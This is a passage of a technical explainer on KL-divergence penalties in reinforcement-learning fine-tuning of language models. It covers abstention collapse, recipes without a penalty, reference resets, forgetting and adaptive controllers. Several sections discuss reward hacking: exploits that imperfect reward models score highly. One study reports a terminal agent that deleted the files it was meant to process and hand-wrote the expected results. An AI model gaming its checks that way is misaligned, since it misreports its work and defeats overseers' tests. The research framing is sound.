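$$\frac{d(pm)}{dv}=p(1-p)\,m$$

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}{dv}=p(1-p)(v-v_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)}{dv}=p-p_{\text{ref}}$$

The reward gradient and the usual KL gradient share the factor p(1 − p), which vanishes as the policy stops answering. The reversed KL gradient doesn't contain it. The paper's simulations use a base policy that answers about 88% of questions and would be right 55% of the time if it answered them all. At λ = 4.5, that makes m about −1.5, and the forces have these sizes:

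| Chance of answering | Reward's push towards abstaining | Usual KL's pull back, before multiplying by β | Reversed KL's pull back, before multiplying by β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.065 | 0.87 |
| 0.01% | 0.00015 | 0.0011 | 0.88 |

With β = 0.05, the usual penalty is too weak to stop the fall in any row. The reversed penalty would balance the reward when the policy still answers about 3% of the time.

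That advantage is harder to get when the KL penalty is estimated from samples, as in the k3 term of GRPO's loss. If the model has a 0.01% chance of answering, fewer than one in a thousand groups of eight samples will contain an answer, so the pull comes in rare but enormous updates.

The arithmetic so far explains why a policy would stop answering questions it usually gets wrong. The policy also stops answering questions it gets right, because all the questions share the parameters that determine whether it answers. Losses on hard questions therefore make it less likely to answer easy ones. Che and colleagues prove that if every question had its own logit, the policy would approach the correct rule as β shrank.

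They also calculate the coefficient below which total abstention has a higher objective than the base policy:

$$\beta_{\text{crit}}=\frac{\text{base policy's expected loss}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\dfrac{1}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}\right]}$$

The denominator is the KL divergence of a policy that always abstains. For the base policy in the table, the expected loss is 0.88 × 1.475 ≈ 1.3 and the divergence is ln(1/0.12) ≈ 2.1, so the critical coefficient is about 0.6. The paper gives 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range. A coefficient above the critical value doesn't guarantee a good policy, since it only ensures that always abstaining is no better than no training.

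Group normalisation makes matters worse. When the model rarely answers, a group of eight samples contains at most one answer. That answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the value of λ. Training therefore favours answering whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%, instead of 82%.

The team tested the theory by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mix of questions on which answering everything loses points. On 500 held-out questions of a kind the model could usually answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten steps in all three runs, although it was still right 94–97% of the time when forced to answer. When the team removed the reward signal for the hard questions but kept their KL penalty, the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with seven billion parameters collapsed just as fast,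 stayed collapsed for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered.

This collapse can be hard to see in training logs, because a policy that loses points when it answers raises its average score towards zero by refusing. The experiments used one model family and forced the first token to choose between answering and refusing, so they did not test free-form refusals.

The proposed repair removes abstention from training. The model must answer every question and report a confidence c, and developers apply the 82% threshold only at deployment. With Y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the reward is

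$$\alpha Y+1-(Y-c)^2$$

The squared term encourages accurate confidence, but on its own it also rewards a model for being predictably wrong. A model that is right 40% of the time and reports 0.4 scores 0.76 on average, while one that is always wrong and reports 0 scores 1. When α is above 1, greater accuracy raises the score from any starting level. With α = 2, the smaller model's share of questions answered rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A small trained readout supplied the confidence, so these results don't show that a model can learn to state it in words.

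### Rewards based on the policy's own output

Some developers try to avoid checking answers by rewarding the policy for being confident, which is close to rewarding low entropy directly. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested four such rewards on a 1.5-billion-parameter programming model. Accuracy rose at first, but by step 100, responses had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to about 1,000 or fewer. GRPO with real tests kept responses at about 5,300 tokens and reached 15.4% accuracy.

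Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.005 changed the final results as follows:

| Reward for | No penalty: accuracy | No penalty: tokens | β = 0.005: accuracy | β = 0.005: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities far from uniform | 9.3% | 607 | 13.0% | 1,460 |
| Low entropy at each token | 13.9% | about 8,100 | 12.7% | 1,038 |
| High probability of the tokens written | 13.9% | about 8,000 | 14.2% | 1,170 |
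| Large gap between the top two tokens | 13.3% | about 8,180 | 14.1% | 1,170 |

The penalty slowed the loss of entropy in most cases but didn't prevent collapse. Its benefit may be smaller than it appears in the table. In the first row, the team measured the penalised run at step 80 and the unpenalised run at step 200. In the remaining rows, the unpenalised runs ended with very long responses, but their responses had also been short at step 100. The penalised runs may have stopped at an earlier stage of the same decline.

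A policy can also collapse while its overall KL divergence stays low. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, studied a policy rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. After long training, it gave the same trivial answer to different problems, and its accuracy was near zero. The divergence rose sharply on the few tokens that state the final answer but much more slowly on the reasoning before them, so the average barely changed.

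The team stopped the reward from directly updating the answer tokens, so the policy could increase agreement only through its reasoning. With this change and a better estimate of the majority view, a seven-billion-parameter model averaged 43.3% over nine benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for plain majority voting and 43.9% for training on known answers. Giving the answer tokens a quarter of the usual gradient did not cause collapse, but giving them three-quarters caused it rapidly.

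### Matching the remedy to the cause

Entropy control suits policies that narrow too early in training. Cui and colleagues found a plain entropy bonus ineffective, so they target the few tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov removes the gradient from a small random selection of high-covariance tokens. KL-Cov penalises the tokens with the highest covariance for moving away from the policy that generated the batch, so it slows individual updates without tying the policy to the original reference. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the team's page in an open training library, lists these average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks:

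| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Asymmetric clipping | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

These gains support controlling entropy more strongly than the fitted curve does, though they could also come from steadier updates. In *PAEC* (2026), entropy still dropped rapidly at the start under Clip-Cov, KL-Cov and a method that penalises entropy below a floor, as it did under GRPO. The penalty took effect only later. *What Broke & Why* reports a Clip-Cov run in which response length eventually collapsed.

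PPO's limit on each update restricts rare tokens more than common ones. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with 80% probability can rise to 96% before clipping removes its gradient, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Asymmetric clipping raises the upper limit to give rare tokens more room. *CE-GPPO* (2025) points out that useful rare tokens can still exceed the higher limit and lose their gradient. Clipping at the lower limit removes gradients that would discourage unlikely bad tokens, which can make entropy explode.

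Neither entropy control nor asymmetric clipping changes the rewards or the reference policy, so neither can widen a narrow optimum. Reversing the KL divergence partly helps. If two answers are equally likely under the reference policy but differ by 0.1 in reward, the reversed penalty at β = 0.001 leaves the lower-scoring one with a probability of about 0.5%, compared with less than one part in 10⁴³ under the usual penalty. But equally rewarded answers keep the same relative odds as under the reference policy. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead reverses the divergence between the policy and a target computed from the rewards in each group. This can balance good responses within the group but cannot bring back an answer that the group doesn't contain.

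Developers have to change the reward or the reference policy to fix a narrow optimum. They can add a reward for responses that differ in meaning from others in the group. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which makes outcomes appear in proportion to their rewards. Two answers with rewards of 1.00 and 0.99 would then have almost equal probabilities. *SAGE* keeps the KL penalty to limit reward exploitation but reshapes the reference policy using signals such as the model's uncertainty.

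More variety can also mean more exploits. In the earlier three-answer example, the target policy at β = 1.2 gave the exploit only 1.1% of the time. If MARA's threshold admits both the better answer and the exploit, each gets a probability of about 17%. Without a KL penalty, dividing rewards by probability would give the exploit a probability of 75%. Both methods remove the disadvantage that rare responses start with, but that disadvantage also kept the exploit rare. They are safer with exact answer checks than with reward models whose highest scores may be mistakes.

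## Too much restraint, and recipes that drop the penalty

The KL penalty discourages behavior that is rare in the starting model, which includes useful skills as well as exploits. For example, a model trained to reason at length must write responses that the starting model would almost never write, and each one adds to the divergence. Many recipes from 2025 and 2026 therefore omit the penalty, while others keep it but replace the reference policy during training.

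### What a fixed reference costs

Suppose that solving a hard problem takes 20 decisions, such as stopping to check a step, and that the reference policy makes each of them 5% of the time. It makes all 20 in about one of every 10²⁶ responses, so a policy that always makes them has a KL divergence from the reference of 20 × ln 20, or about 60 nats. If a correct answer earns 1 point and β is 0.04, as in DeepSeekMath, the penalty of 2.4 points exceeds the reward, and the target policy leaves the problem unsolved. The reward exceeds the penalty only when β is below about 1/60, or 0.017.

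A coefficient that low also allows exploits. The one-in-a-million exploit from the first section adds only 13.8 nats of KL divergence, so if it earns the same single point, it becomes the dominant response at any β below about 0.07. No coefficient allows this skill and prevents this exploit, because the penalty depends only on how unlikely a response was.

Skills that the starting model already has incur a much smaller penalty. If it solves a problem in 1% of attempts, solving it every time requires only 4.6 nats of KL divergence, a penalty of 0.18 points at β = 0.04. Real runs exceed this minimum because wording and style change too. A shift of 0.01 nats per token adds 80 nats over an 8,000-token response.

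How much a strong penalty hinders learning also depends on how the recipe scales the reward. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) counts how many successful groups of responses small models need under different recipes, including one with a very strong penalty of β = 1. Runs that combined that penalty with dividing the reward by each group's standard deviation needed about as many successful groups as runs with neither. The division strengthens the push from the reward, so it probably offset the penalty.

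### Why checkable rewards weaken the case

A low β moves the policy towards the reward model's largest errors. When an exact check replaces the reward model, the policy has much less to exploit because the highest-scoring responses are the correct ones.

In an experiment by Mittal and colleagues, training without a KL penalty needed early stopping only when the reward was poor. They trained Qwen2.5-3B for 500 steps with each of two rewards and tested it on 500 problems. When the reward was for correct answers, the model solved 66.8% of the problems at the checkpoint that early stopping would have chosen and 66.9% at the end of training. When the reward was for text to which the starting model assigned high probability, it solved 63.5% at the early-stopping checkpoint but only 19.6% at the end.

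Automatic checks can also be wrong. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained terminal agents, models that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. They generated about 14,600 tasks, each with its own automatic check, and later had a language model audit them. It judged that 76% of the checks were too weak to confirm that the agent had finished the task, and that another 11% of tasks exposed the answer or the tests. It found only 8% free of faults. The team then repaired most of the faulty tasks and dropped the rest.

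A light review of the trained agent's test runs found two clear cases of cheating. In one, the agent deleted the documents it was supposed to process, created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the expected results by hand. Both attempts scored zero, so the checks worked in these cases. But a reward computed by a program is not automatically safe to optimise without restraint.

### Recipes without a penalty

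*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, trains a 32-billion-parameter base model on mathematics. Its developers argue that the KL penalty is unnecessary because a model learning long reasoning can move far from its starting point. They score correct answers +1 and all others −1, partly to avoid using a reward model that the trained model could exploit.

Their argument explains why they expected a large divergence, but neither it nor their results show whether a weak penalty would have done harm. Their plain GRPO run scored 30% on the AIME 2024 competition, and five changes to length handling, clipping, loss averaging and sampling raised the score to 50%. The published breakdown gives the score after each change but has no separate entry for removing the penalty.

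*GLM-5* (2026) describes a large open model from China whose developers removed the KL term from the reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". That stage used right-or-wrong rewards for mathematics, science, code and problems that need tools. Lambert writes in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* that the recipes for Moonshot's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have no KL penalty and no reference policy.

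The terminal-agent study tried training with and without a KL penalty. Runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. A small penalty made the collapses less severe but gave a lower reward overall than no penalty. Ivison and colleagues give no coefficient or curves for this comparison, so we can't tell whether an even smaller penalty would have worked better. Their final recipe sets β to 0 and relies on large groups of responses and a different limit on updates. It raised a nine-billion-parameter model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite, a test of terminal tasks, from 41.9% to 57.2%.

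Jin and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they repeated their confidence-reward experiment on a seven-billion-parameter model. With two of the rewards, a small penalty preserved more entropy but did not substantially improve final accuracy.

### Replacing the reference policy

Other developers keep the penalty but reset the reference during training, as ProRL (2025) does. Each reset makes the current policy the new reference, which returns the divergence to zero, so the penalty no longer applies to what the policy has already learned.

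The formula for the target policy shows what this allows. If training reaches the target before each reset, every round multiplies a response's probability by exp(w·r/β) and rescales. After k rounds,

$$\pi_k(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,w\,r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where π_ref is the original reference. This is the target for a single round with a coefficient of β/k. In the 20-decision example, one round at β = 0.04 multiplies the odds of the skill by e²⁵, which is too little to make up for 60 nats, but three rounds multiply them by e⁷⁵. In practice the policy must also sample a behaviour before training can reinforce it. It therefore has to build up such a skill through partial versions that already raise its success rate.

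Resets help exploits in the same way. This is the earlier three-answer example, with β = 1.2 in every round:

| Round | KL from latest reference (nats) | KL from starting model (nats) | Better answer | Exploit | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 20.0% | 1.1% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.57 | 33.3% | 9.4% | −0.14 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 2.87 | 30.8% | 46.2% | −2.0 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 5.68 | 10.8% | 85.7% | −4.2 |

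The policy stays within half a nat of its latest reference, yet by the fourth round it mostly produces the exploit. β limits how far the policy moves in each round, but nothing limits the total movement. When a recipe resets the reference, its β therefore means little without the number of resets.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* why using a very low β with a fixed reference can be a much slower way to do the same job. They measure a policy's *coverage* by the average number of samples it needs to produce a best response. In a problem they construct, the starting model needs at most six. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method behind PPO and GRPO, at first makes the best response much rarer, even though the average reward keeps rising.

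A small example shows how this can begin. Suppose responses A, B and C earn rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0, and have probabilities of 15%, 65% and 20%. The average reward is 0.77. Under the update rule from the previous section, the logits change in proportion to +0.035 for A, +0.119 for B and −0.154 for C. The probability-weighted average of these changes is +0.052. A's logit rises by less than this average, so A becomes less likely even though it has the highest reward.

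In the problem Huang and colleagues construct, a policy that ends within ε of the highest reward first passes through a stage where its coverage is exponentially bad in 1/√ε. The gradient then almost vanishes, and training stalls on a long plateau. A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't prevent this, because β must be about as small as ε to get within ε of the highest reward, and a penalty that weak pulls the policy back only after coverage has collapsed.

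Resets allow a strong penalty instead. Each round is then easy and keeps good responses common enough to sample, and a series of rounds can still reach the best policy. The team proves this for simplified versions of PPO and GRPO that train only a final layer on top of fixed features, and for the loss behind Kimi's 2025 models, which fits the logarithm of a policy ratio to the reward. That loss acts like a KL penalty with resets, so a recipe can restrain each round without an explicit penalty.

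These proofs assume the reward is correct, so they show that resets make optimisation easier but don't establish that resets make it safer. For imperfect rewards, the best evidence for resets is still the summarisation experiment by Ackermann's team, in which they beat every fixed KL coefficient. The three-answer table shows how resets can fail when the exploit scores highest.

### Using the reference model as an editor

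In March 2026, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, proposed a different use for the frozen model. The policy writes a response, and the frozen model then receives it with instructions to correct errors and copy everything else word for word. If the corrected version earns a higher reward, training adds a penalty of

$$-\eta\sum_t \ln\pi(a'_t\mid x,\,a'_{<t})$$

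where a′ is the corrected response, x is the prompt and η sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is large when the policy would have been unlikely to write the correction. A response that the editor leaves unchanged earns the same reward as before, so it adds no penalty, however far the policy has moved from the frozen model.

The team trained a three-billion-parameter model with PPO on dialogue and programming, using either the editor, a standard KL penalty or no constraint. Under the KL penalty, the divergence soon levelled off and the reward stopped improving. With no constraint, the reward rose at first, then dropped suddenly as the divergence shot up. With the editor, the reward and the divergence both kept rising. In a second test on a 1.5-billion-parameter programming model, adding the editor to DAPO improved scores on four benchmarks by an average of 30.8% in relative terms.

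The programming results are more convincing than the dialogue results, where the reported reward came from the reward model that the policy was training on, so a higher score could partly reflect exploitation. If the editor turns a high-scoring exploit into an honest answer, the score falls and training discards the correction. The method can therefore repair gibberish, which usually scores badly, but not an error that the reward model scores highly. The editor also has to generate a second response for each one the policy writes.

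### Forgetting

Without the penalty, a model might also lose skills that the new training doesn't exercise. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning preserves such skills fairly well even without a penalty. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and left the other scores nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which imitates fixed example answers, reached similar scores on the new task but lowered the other scores much more.

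They looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting, and the best was the KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. In a small image classifier, it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The team had trained the classifier to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then trained it further on the digits alone. In the language-model experiments, R² was lower, at 0.71. The measure was KL(π_ref‖π), the reverse of the order in the usual penalty, although the usual order did nearly as well in the image task, at 0.93.

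*Retaining by Doing* (2025) finds a weaker link. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and lost performance was 0.52 (an R² of about 0.27). Reinforcement learning again moved the model less and caused less forgetting. But a larger divergence did not always mean a larger loss, so divergence on the new task is a useful but imprecise warning sign of forgetting.

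Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage to *on-policy* training, in which the model learns from its own samples. On the science task, a method that reinforced only correct samples behaved like GRPO, while a method that learned from fixed good and bad examples behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The source of the examples therefore mattered more than whether training discouraged bad ones. On the image task, supervised training did better than reinforcement learning when the labels came from the perfect solution closest to the original network.

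They also prove, under idealised conditions and for right-or-wrong rewards, that policy-gradient training converges to the fully correct policy closest to its starting point. That policy keeps the correct responses in their original proportions, and training with a KL penalty targets the same policy as β approaches zero. Ordinary gradient steps only come near it. In the previous section's example, training without a penalty changed the odds between two correct answers from 9:1 to about 81:1. The final policy was still only 0.70 nats from its start, compared with 0.64 nats for the closest policy with the same accuracy.

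Reinforcement learning can still cause forgetting. When Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT in 2022, the model got worse at several public language benchmarks. Raising the KL coefficient lowered the reward substantially and never fully restored the scores on two reading-comprehension tests. Mixing in gradients from the original pretraining text restored them with little loss of reward. Lambert gives the extra term as

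$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining text}}\,[\ln\pi(x)]$$

where γ sets its weight. A KL penalty compares the two policies only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning and protects other abilities indirectly. Pretraining text exercises those abilities directly.

Developers who drop the penalty can also repair the damage afterwards. GLM-5 went through several stages of reinforcement learning, and its developers report that training for one goal after another can gradually erode earlier skills. They therefore ended with *distillation*, using checkpoints from the earlier stages as teachers. The advantage of each token in that stage is

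$$\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}}{\pi}$$

*GLM-5* removes the KL term from its reasoning stage but later devotes a whole stage to reducing a KL divergence. The objective in that later stage is the token-by-token KL penalty, with the teacher as the reference policy and no reward.

The terminal agents, trained with no penalty, seem to have lost little. Training on terminal tasks raised the nine-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition mathematics from 73.3% to 91.1% when it could use the terminal. Its score on a test of fixing software bugs rose from 44.0% to 53.5%. Both tests are close to the training tasks, so they are weak evidence about distant skills such as creative writing.

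### Drift from the policy that wrote the samples

Recipes without a KL penalty often restrain the policy in another way, by limiting how far it can differ from the policy that generated its samples. The samples may come from an older copy of the policy. Even when the two have the same weights, they can differ because developers usually generate text with one program and train with another, and small numerical differences between the programs change the token probabilities.

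Small mismatches can ruin a training run. GLM-5 uses an operation that selects which earlier tokens the model attends to. When its developers used fast versions of this operation that could give different results for the same input, performance fell drastically after a few training steps. A slower version that always gave the same result solved the problem. In the terminal-agent study, instability increased after about ten turns and did not appear in pilot runs with fewer than five. Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision greatly reduced the largest mismatches.

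A KL penalty towards the starting model doesn't address this problem directly, so developers compare the two current sets of probabilities. GLM-5 ignores a token if its probability in the training program is less than half or more than twice its probability in the sampling program. The terminal-agent recipe uses Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which looks at the absolute difference and has a threshold of 0.1. The two rules can disagree:

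| Probability when sampled | Probability in training | Ratio | Difference | Ratio rule | Difference rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3 | 0.002 | Ignore | Keep |
| 90% | 75% | 0.83 | 0.15 | Keep | Ignore |

A tiny numerical error can triple a rare token's probability, so the ratio rule reacts strongly to rare tokens. The difference rule reacts to common tokens, because the same relative change in their probability moves much more of the policy's total probability. In the terminal-agent experiments, DPPO limited collapse better than ordinary GRPO, though runs could still become unstable.

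A KL penalty can do a similar job if its reference is the policy that generated the batch. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) adds such a penalty, with β = 0.04, to its GRPO baseline in experiments that train small models from scratch. Without the penalty, the baseline collapsed when the reward came only at the end of a task, and its error rate rose during training.

Like PPO's clipping, these methods don't limit the total distance from the starting model, because the policy they compare against is updated during training. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates, each limited to a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. If the updates point in unrelated directions, the total can reach about 10 nats. But a consistent reward error pushes every update in the same direction. If they all point the same way, the square roots of the divergences add up, as they do when a bell curve shifts sideways, and the total can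 reach about 10,000 nats.

Gao and colleagues note that even without a KL penalty, PPO's built-in limit on each update makes the policy diverge much more slowly from its starting point. This limit also seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they could not explain why. But once a policy produces an exploit in 99% of its responses, the sampling and training programs both assign the exploit a high probability, so a rule triggered by mismatches between them does not affect it.

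The total divergence can also level off without a penalty. Lambert shows a GRPO run of a seven-billion-parameter model with β = 0. The reward climbed over about a million responses, while the divergence from the starting model rose and then fluctuated. Lambert calls this pattern healthy, but nothing in the recipe guaranteed it, and the team could see it only because they kept a copy of the starting model for comparison.

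## Adjusting the penalty while training runs

Runs with the same KL coefficient, β, can end up at different distances from the starting model, because the distance also depends on the reward, which responses the policy happens to sample, and how long training lasts. Instead of fixing β, developers can choose a target KL divergence and let the training program adjust β. Ziegler and colleagues let β vary in some experiments because the KL divergence differed between random seeds at the same β, which made runs hard to compare.

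### The first controller

After each update, the program compares the measured divergence with a target of K nats. It expresses the gap as a fraction of the target, limits that fraction to 0.2 in either direction, and changes β by a tenth of the result:

$$e=\min\Bigl(0.2,\;\max\Bigl(-0.2,\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}}{K}-1\Bigr)\Bigr),\qquad \beta\leftarrow\beta\,(1+0.1\,e)$$

Suppose the target divergence is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9. The divergence is 50% too high, but the limit reduces this error to 20%, and β rises by a tenth of that, or 2%. At that rate β doubles in about 35 updates. A divergence of 60 nats would also raise β by 2%, while 6.6 nats, which is 10% too high, would raise it by 1%.

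Ziegler's team trained a model to continue stories in a given style, using about 1,950 batches of 1,024 responses. If β changes once per batch, doubling it takes less than 2% of the run, and a tenfold change takes about 6%.

The team set KL targets of 6 nats for vividly descriptive text and 10 nats for cheerful text. For summaries, it kept β fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. These values are of historical interest only, since they apply to GPT-2 with normalised rewards and responses of at most 75 tokens.

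Lambert traces adaptive KL penalties to an early variant of PPO that doubled or halved the coefficient β to keep the KL divergence near a target. He says that practice has since returned to a small fixed coefficient or none. The developers of TRL, a widely used training library, removed its adaptive controller when they rewrote the code.

Under a controller, the reward weight w affects how the run reaches its target divergence but not where it should settle. If developers double w, the policy moves further, the divergence exceeds the target, and β rises until it has doubled too. The target policy is then the same as before.

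### Lag and overshoot

Because β changes slowly, it can be far too high or too low for many updates. The divergence starts at zero, so β falls by 2% per update until the divergence comes within 20% of its target. If that takes 100 updates, β drops to 13% of its starting value. The divergence then passes the target with little penalty to slow it, and β needs about another 100 updates to recover.

By that time the penalty can be very large, because it is the product of β and the divergence. At β = 0.05 and 6 nats, it subtracts an average of 0.3 points from the reward. If the divergence reaches 40 nats while β climbs to 0.2, it subtracts 8 points, far more than the typical difference in reward between two responses when rewards have a standard deviation of 1. Moving back towards the reference policy then raises the objective more than improving the answers does.

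In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained a 125-million-parameter chat model with PPO and Ziegler's controller. With β starting at 0.05, the reward rose and then began to drop midway through the run. They attribute the drop to a large divergence that made the KL term dominate the reward. Without KL control, PPO reached a higher reward at a much higher divergence.

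This result came from one small model and one random seed, and the team also saw instability without the controller, so the controller can't fully explain it. The score came from the reward model used in training, so the unrestrained run's higher reward may not have been a real improvement. The team's own method keeps the coefficient fixed and fits the policy's log-probabilities directly to a target like the one in the optimal-policy formula. It kept the divergence steadier than PPO did in most of the experiments, though not with the six-billion-parameter model.

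KL divergence measures only how far the policy has moved from the reference model, so a controller can hold it exactly at the target while the policy gets worse. In the three-answer example, a target of 1.2 nats corresponds to β = 0.5, where the policy gives the exploit 19.8% of the time and does worse than it would with no training.

A target can also be too high to reach. No policy that maximises the reward in that example is more than 6.9 nats from the reference, so with a target of 10 nats the controller would keep cutting β, to less than a thousandth of its starting value after 350 updates. The same can happen in a real run once the policy has learned what it can from the reward. With β close to zero, the policy then starts to optimise tiny differences in score, many of which are noise. A minimum value for β prevents this, but sometimes keeps the KL divergence below the target.

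### A KL budget as a constraint

Optimisation theory has a standard way to treat a budget. Instead of choosing a penalty, developers state the problem as maximising reward while the divergence stays at or below K nats, and then search for the policy and the price together:

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\beta\ge 0}\;\; w\,\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,(\mathrm{KL}-K)$$

Here β is a *Lagrange multiplier*, a price on breaking the constraint. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price:

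$$\beta\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\beta+\eta\,(\mathrm{KL}-K)\bigr)$$

where η sets the step size. With a budget of 0.062 nats in the three-answer example, β = 1 gives a divergence of 0.10, so β rises. At β = 2 the divergence is 0.017, so β falls. The two movements meet at β = 1.2. If the budget is too large to matter, β falls to zero and stays there.

Ziegler's controller is similar to the additive rule, but it changes β by a percentage instead of a fixed amount. It therefore behaves the same whatever the scale of the reward, although it takes a long time to correct a badly scaled starting value. With the additive rule, developers who multiply all rewards by 10 also have to multiply η by 10.

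Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* why the additive rule tends to oscillate. The multiplier is a running total of past violations, which control engineers call *integral control*, so it keeps rising until the divergence falls back within the budget. By then the multiplier is too high, so the policy moves too far back toward the reference model, and the cycle repeats. Ziegler's team called its rule a proportional controller because each change in the logarithm of β is proportional to the clipped error, but β still accumulates past errors and can overshoot in the same way.

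Proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control adds two terms. Applied to a KL budget, the rule is

$$\beta=\max\bigl(0,\;K_P\,\Delta+K_I\,S+K_D\,D\bigr)$$

where Δ is the current excess over the budget, S is the running total of excesses (never below zero), and D is the rise in the divergence since the last update (zero if it fell). Take a budget of 6 nats, with K_P and K_D at 0.01 and K_I at 0.001. If the divergence has just risen from 8 to 9 and S is 40, β is 0.03 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.08. If the next reading is 6.5, β drops to about 0.046. The running total alone would have gone from 0.040 to 0.0405, still rising while the problem was nearly over.

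Stooke and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to reach goals without touching hazards. A limit on contacts took the place of the KL budget. The proportional term damped the oscillations and worked over a wide range of settings, and the derivative term removed overshoot. A very fast integral term also stopped the oscillations, but the penalty then swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward.

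Two of the team's other techniques address problems that KL controllers also have. Dividing the whole objective by 1 + β keeps a large penalty from causing a destructively large update. Rescaling the cost gradient to match the size of the reward gradient made training nearly identical across a hundredfold range of reward scales. Language-model training has noisier rewards and far larger policies, so the gains from PID control may not carry over.

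### Holding each reward at a threshold

A budget limits distance, but over-optimisation happens when a proxy reward rises beyond the point where it is useful. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, therefore put the constraints on the rewards. Their main method looks for the policy closest to the starting model whose average reward on each component i equals a threshold θᵢ. The multipliers μᵢ now belong to the rewards, and the best policy for given multipliers has a familiar form:

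$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Bigl(\sum_i\mu_i\,r_i(y)\Bigr)$$

Each μᵢ acts as w/β for one reward. It rises while that reward is below its threshold and falls while the reward is above it. μᵢ can also become negative, in which case training pushes the reward back down.

With a single reward, setting a reward threshold yields the same family of policies as setting a KL budget. In the three-answer example, a threshold of 0.23 on the mean proxy reward again leads to β = 1.2. But harmless changes of habit, such as a new closing phrase, count as progress towards a KL budget and not towards a reward threshold, where the objective favours removing them. With several rewards, the multipliers also replace fixed weights that developers would have to tune by hand.

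The experiment used GPT-2 to write the next line of everyday conversations. One reward used the METEOR metric to measure word overlap with the real next line, and the other depended on whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question. The team averaged six other measures of wording and variety as a substitute for human judgement.

To find the thresholds, the researchers trained on each reward separately, without a KL penalty and with five seeds each. Both times, the evaluation score rose and then fell. They call the reward value at the peak a *proxy point*. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two separate peaks. The researchers therefore fitted a surface to all the measurements and used the reward values at its maximum, 0.23 for METEOR and 0.48 for intent.

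They then compared several objectives over 128,000 training steps:

| Objective | Result |
|---|---|
| Stay close to the start, with each reward exactly at its threshold | Best evaluation score at the end |
| Stay close to the start, with each reward at or above its threshold | Nearly as good, but the intent reward went past its threshold |
| Raise both rewards, with neither above its threshold | Thresholds respected, but training was less stable and scores were lower than for the other two |
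| Fixed reward weights with an adaptive KL penalty | Lower scores than the first two |

The team used ten trial runs to choose the fixed weights and ten to find the thresholds, so the comparison was fair in that respect. The fixed-weight baseline also had a KL controller, so controlling the rewards improved on controlling the divergence alone. When training lasted three times as long, the threshold method held up better than the fixed weights. Setting the thresholds 10% lower gave faster early gains but a lower plateau, while setting them 10% higher let the policy over-optimise.

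The evaluation score is a weak measure of quality, and the team says it did not design the score to model human preferences. In one sample, a university has rejected the speaker, and the model trained with the best method replies, "What did you do?" The experiment shows that thresholds can keep a policy near the peak of a chosen measure, but this is useful only if the measure is good.

Choosing thresholds also requires that measure during development. Moskovitz and colleagues regard this as a weakness of every method they tried, and suggest that well-funded developers could pause training now and then to ask people for ratings. To reduce the number of training steps, they tried a search that adjusts the thresholds within a single run, using occasional evaluations. It took 256,000 steps, compared with 1.28 million for ten trial runs, and performed well. However, few pairs of thresholds were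 achievable in this task, so the search may have started close to a good pair.

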